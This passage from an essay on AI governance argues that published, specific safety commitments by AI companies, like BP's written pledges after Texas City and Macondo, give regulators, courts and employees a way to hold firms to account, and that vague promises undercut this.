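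BP's history is nevertheless a strong argument for putting specific promises in writing. When OSHA's inspectors returned to Texas City in 2009, they could compare the refinery with what BP had agreed to fix in 2005, and BP eventually paid the penalty for the uncorrected faults in full. It contested the other citations and settled most of them for much less than OSHA had proposed. Because OMS set out what should have happened, the CSB could likewise show that BP had not applied it at Macondo. In the shareholders' suit, allegations about BP's specific statements survived longer than those about its general ones.

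Before most AI companies had published a framework, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argued that reporting would let outside experts verify developers' safety claims, and that the extra scrutiny would push less cautious companies to invest more in safety. There is still little evidence that companies have changed their behaviour, but publishing the frameworks has affected the law. As GovAI points out, the voluntary frameworks became a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the European Union. Without them, legislators would have found it harder to require companies to write and follow such documents.

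Publication can help staff as well. An employee who believes OpenAI skipped a model's safety review can cite the company's own words, which is a stronger objection than a general worry that it is moving too fast. A board member or regulator can use the same words to ask specific questions.

The benefit depends on companies continuing to make promises that someone could catch them breaking. Anthropic drew heavy criticism for dropping a clear commitment, which a company could avoid by never making one. Mowshowitz reports people asking why any other company should make the commitment if Anthropic could not. If critics and courts are hardest on specific promises, lawyers will advise companies to write vague ones. Regulators can reduce the advantage of vagueness by requiring particular details from everyone, as the European code does for its signatories, who must specify measurable levels of risk.
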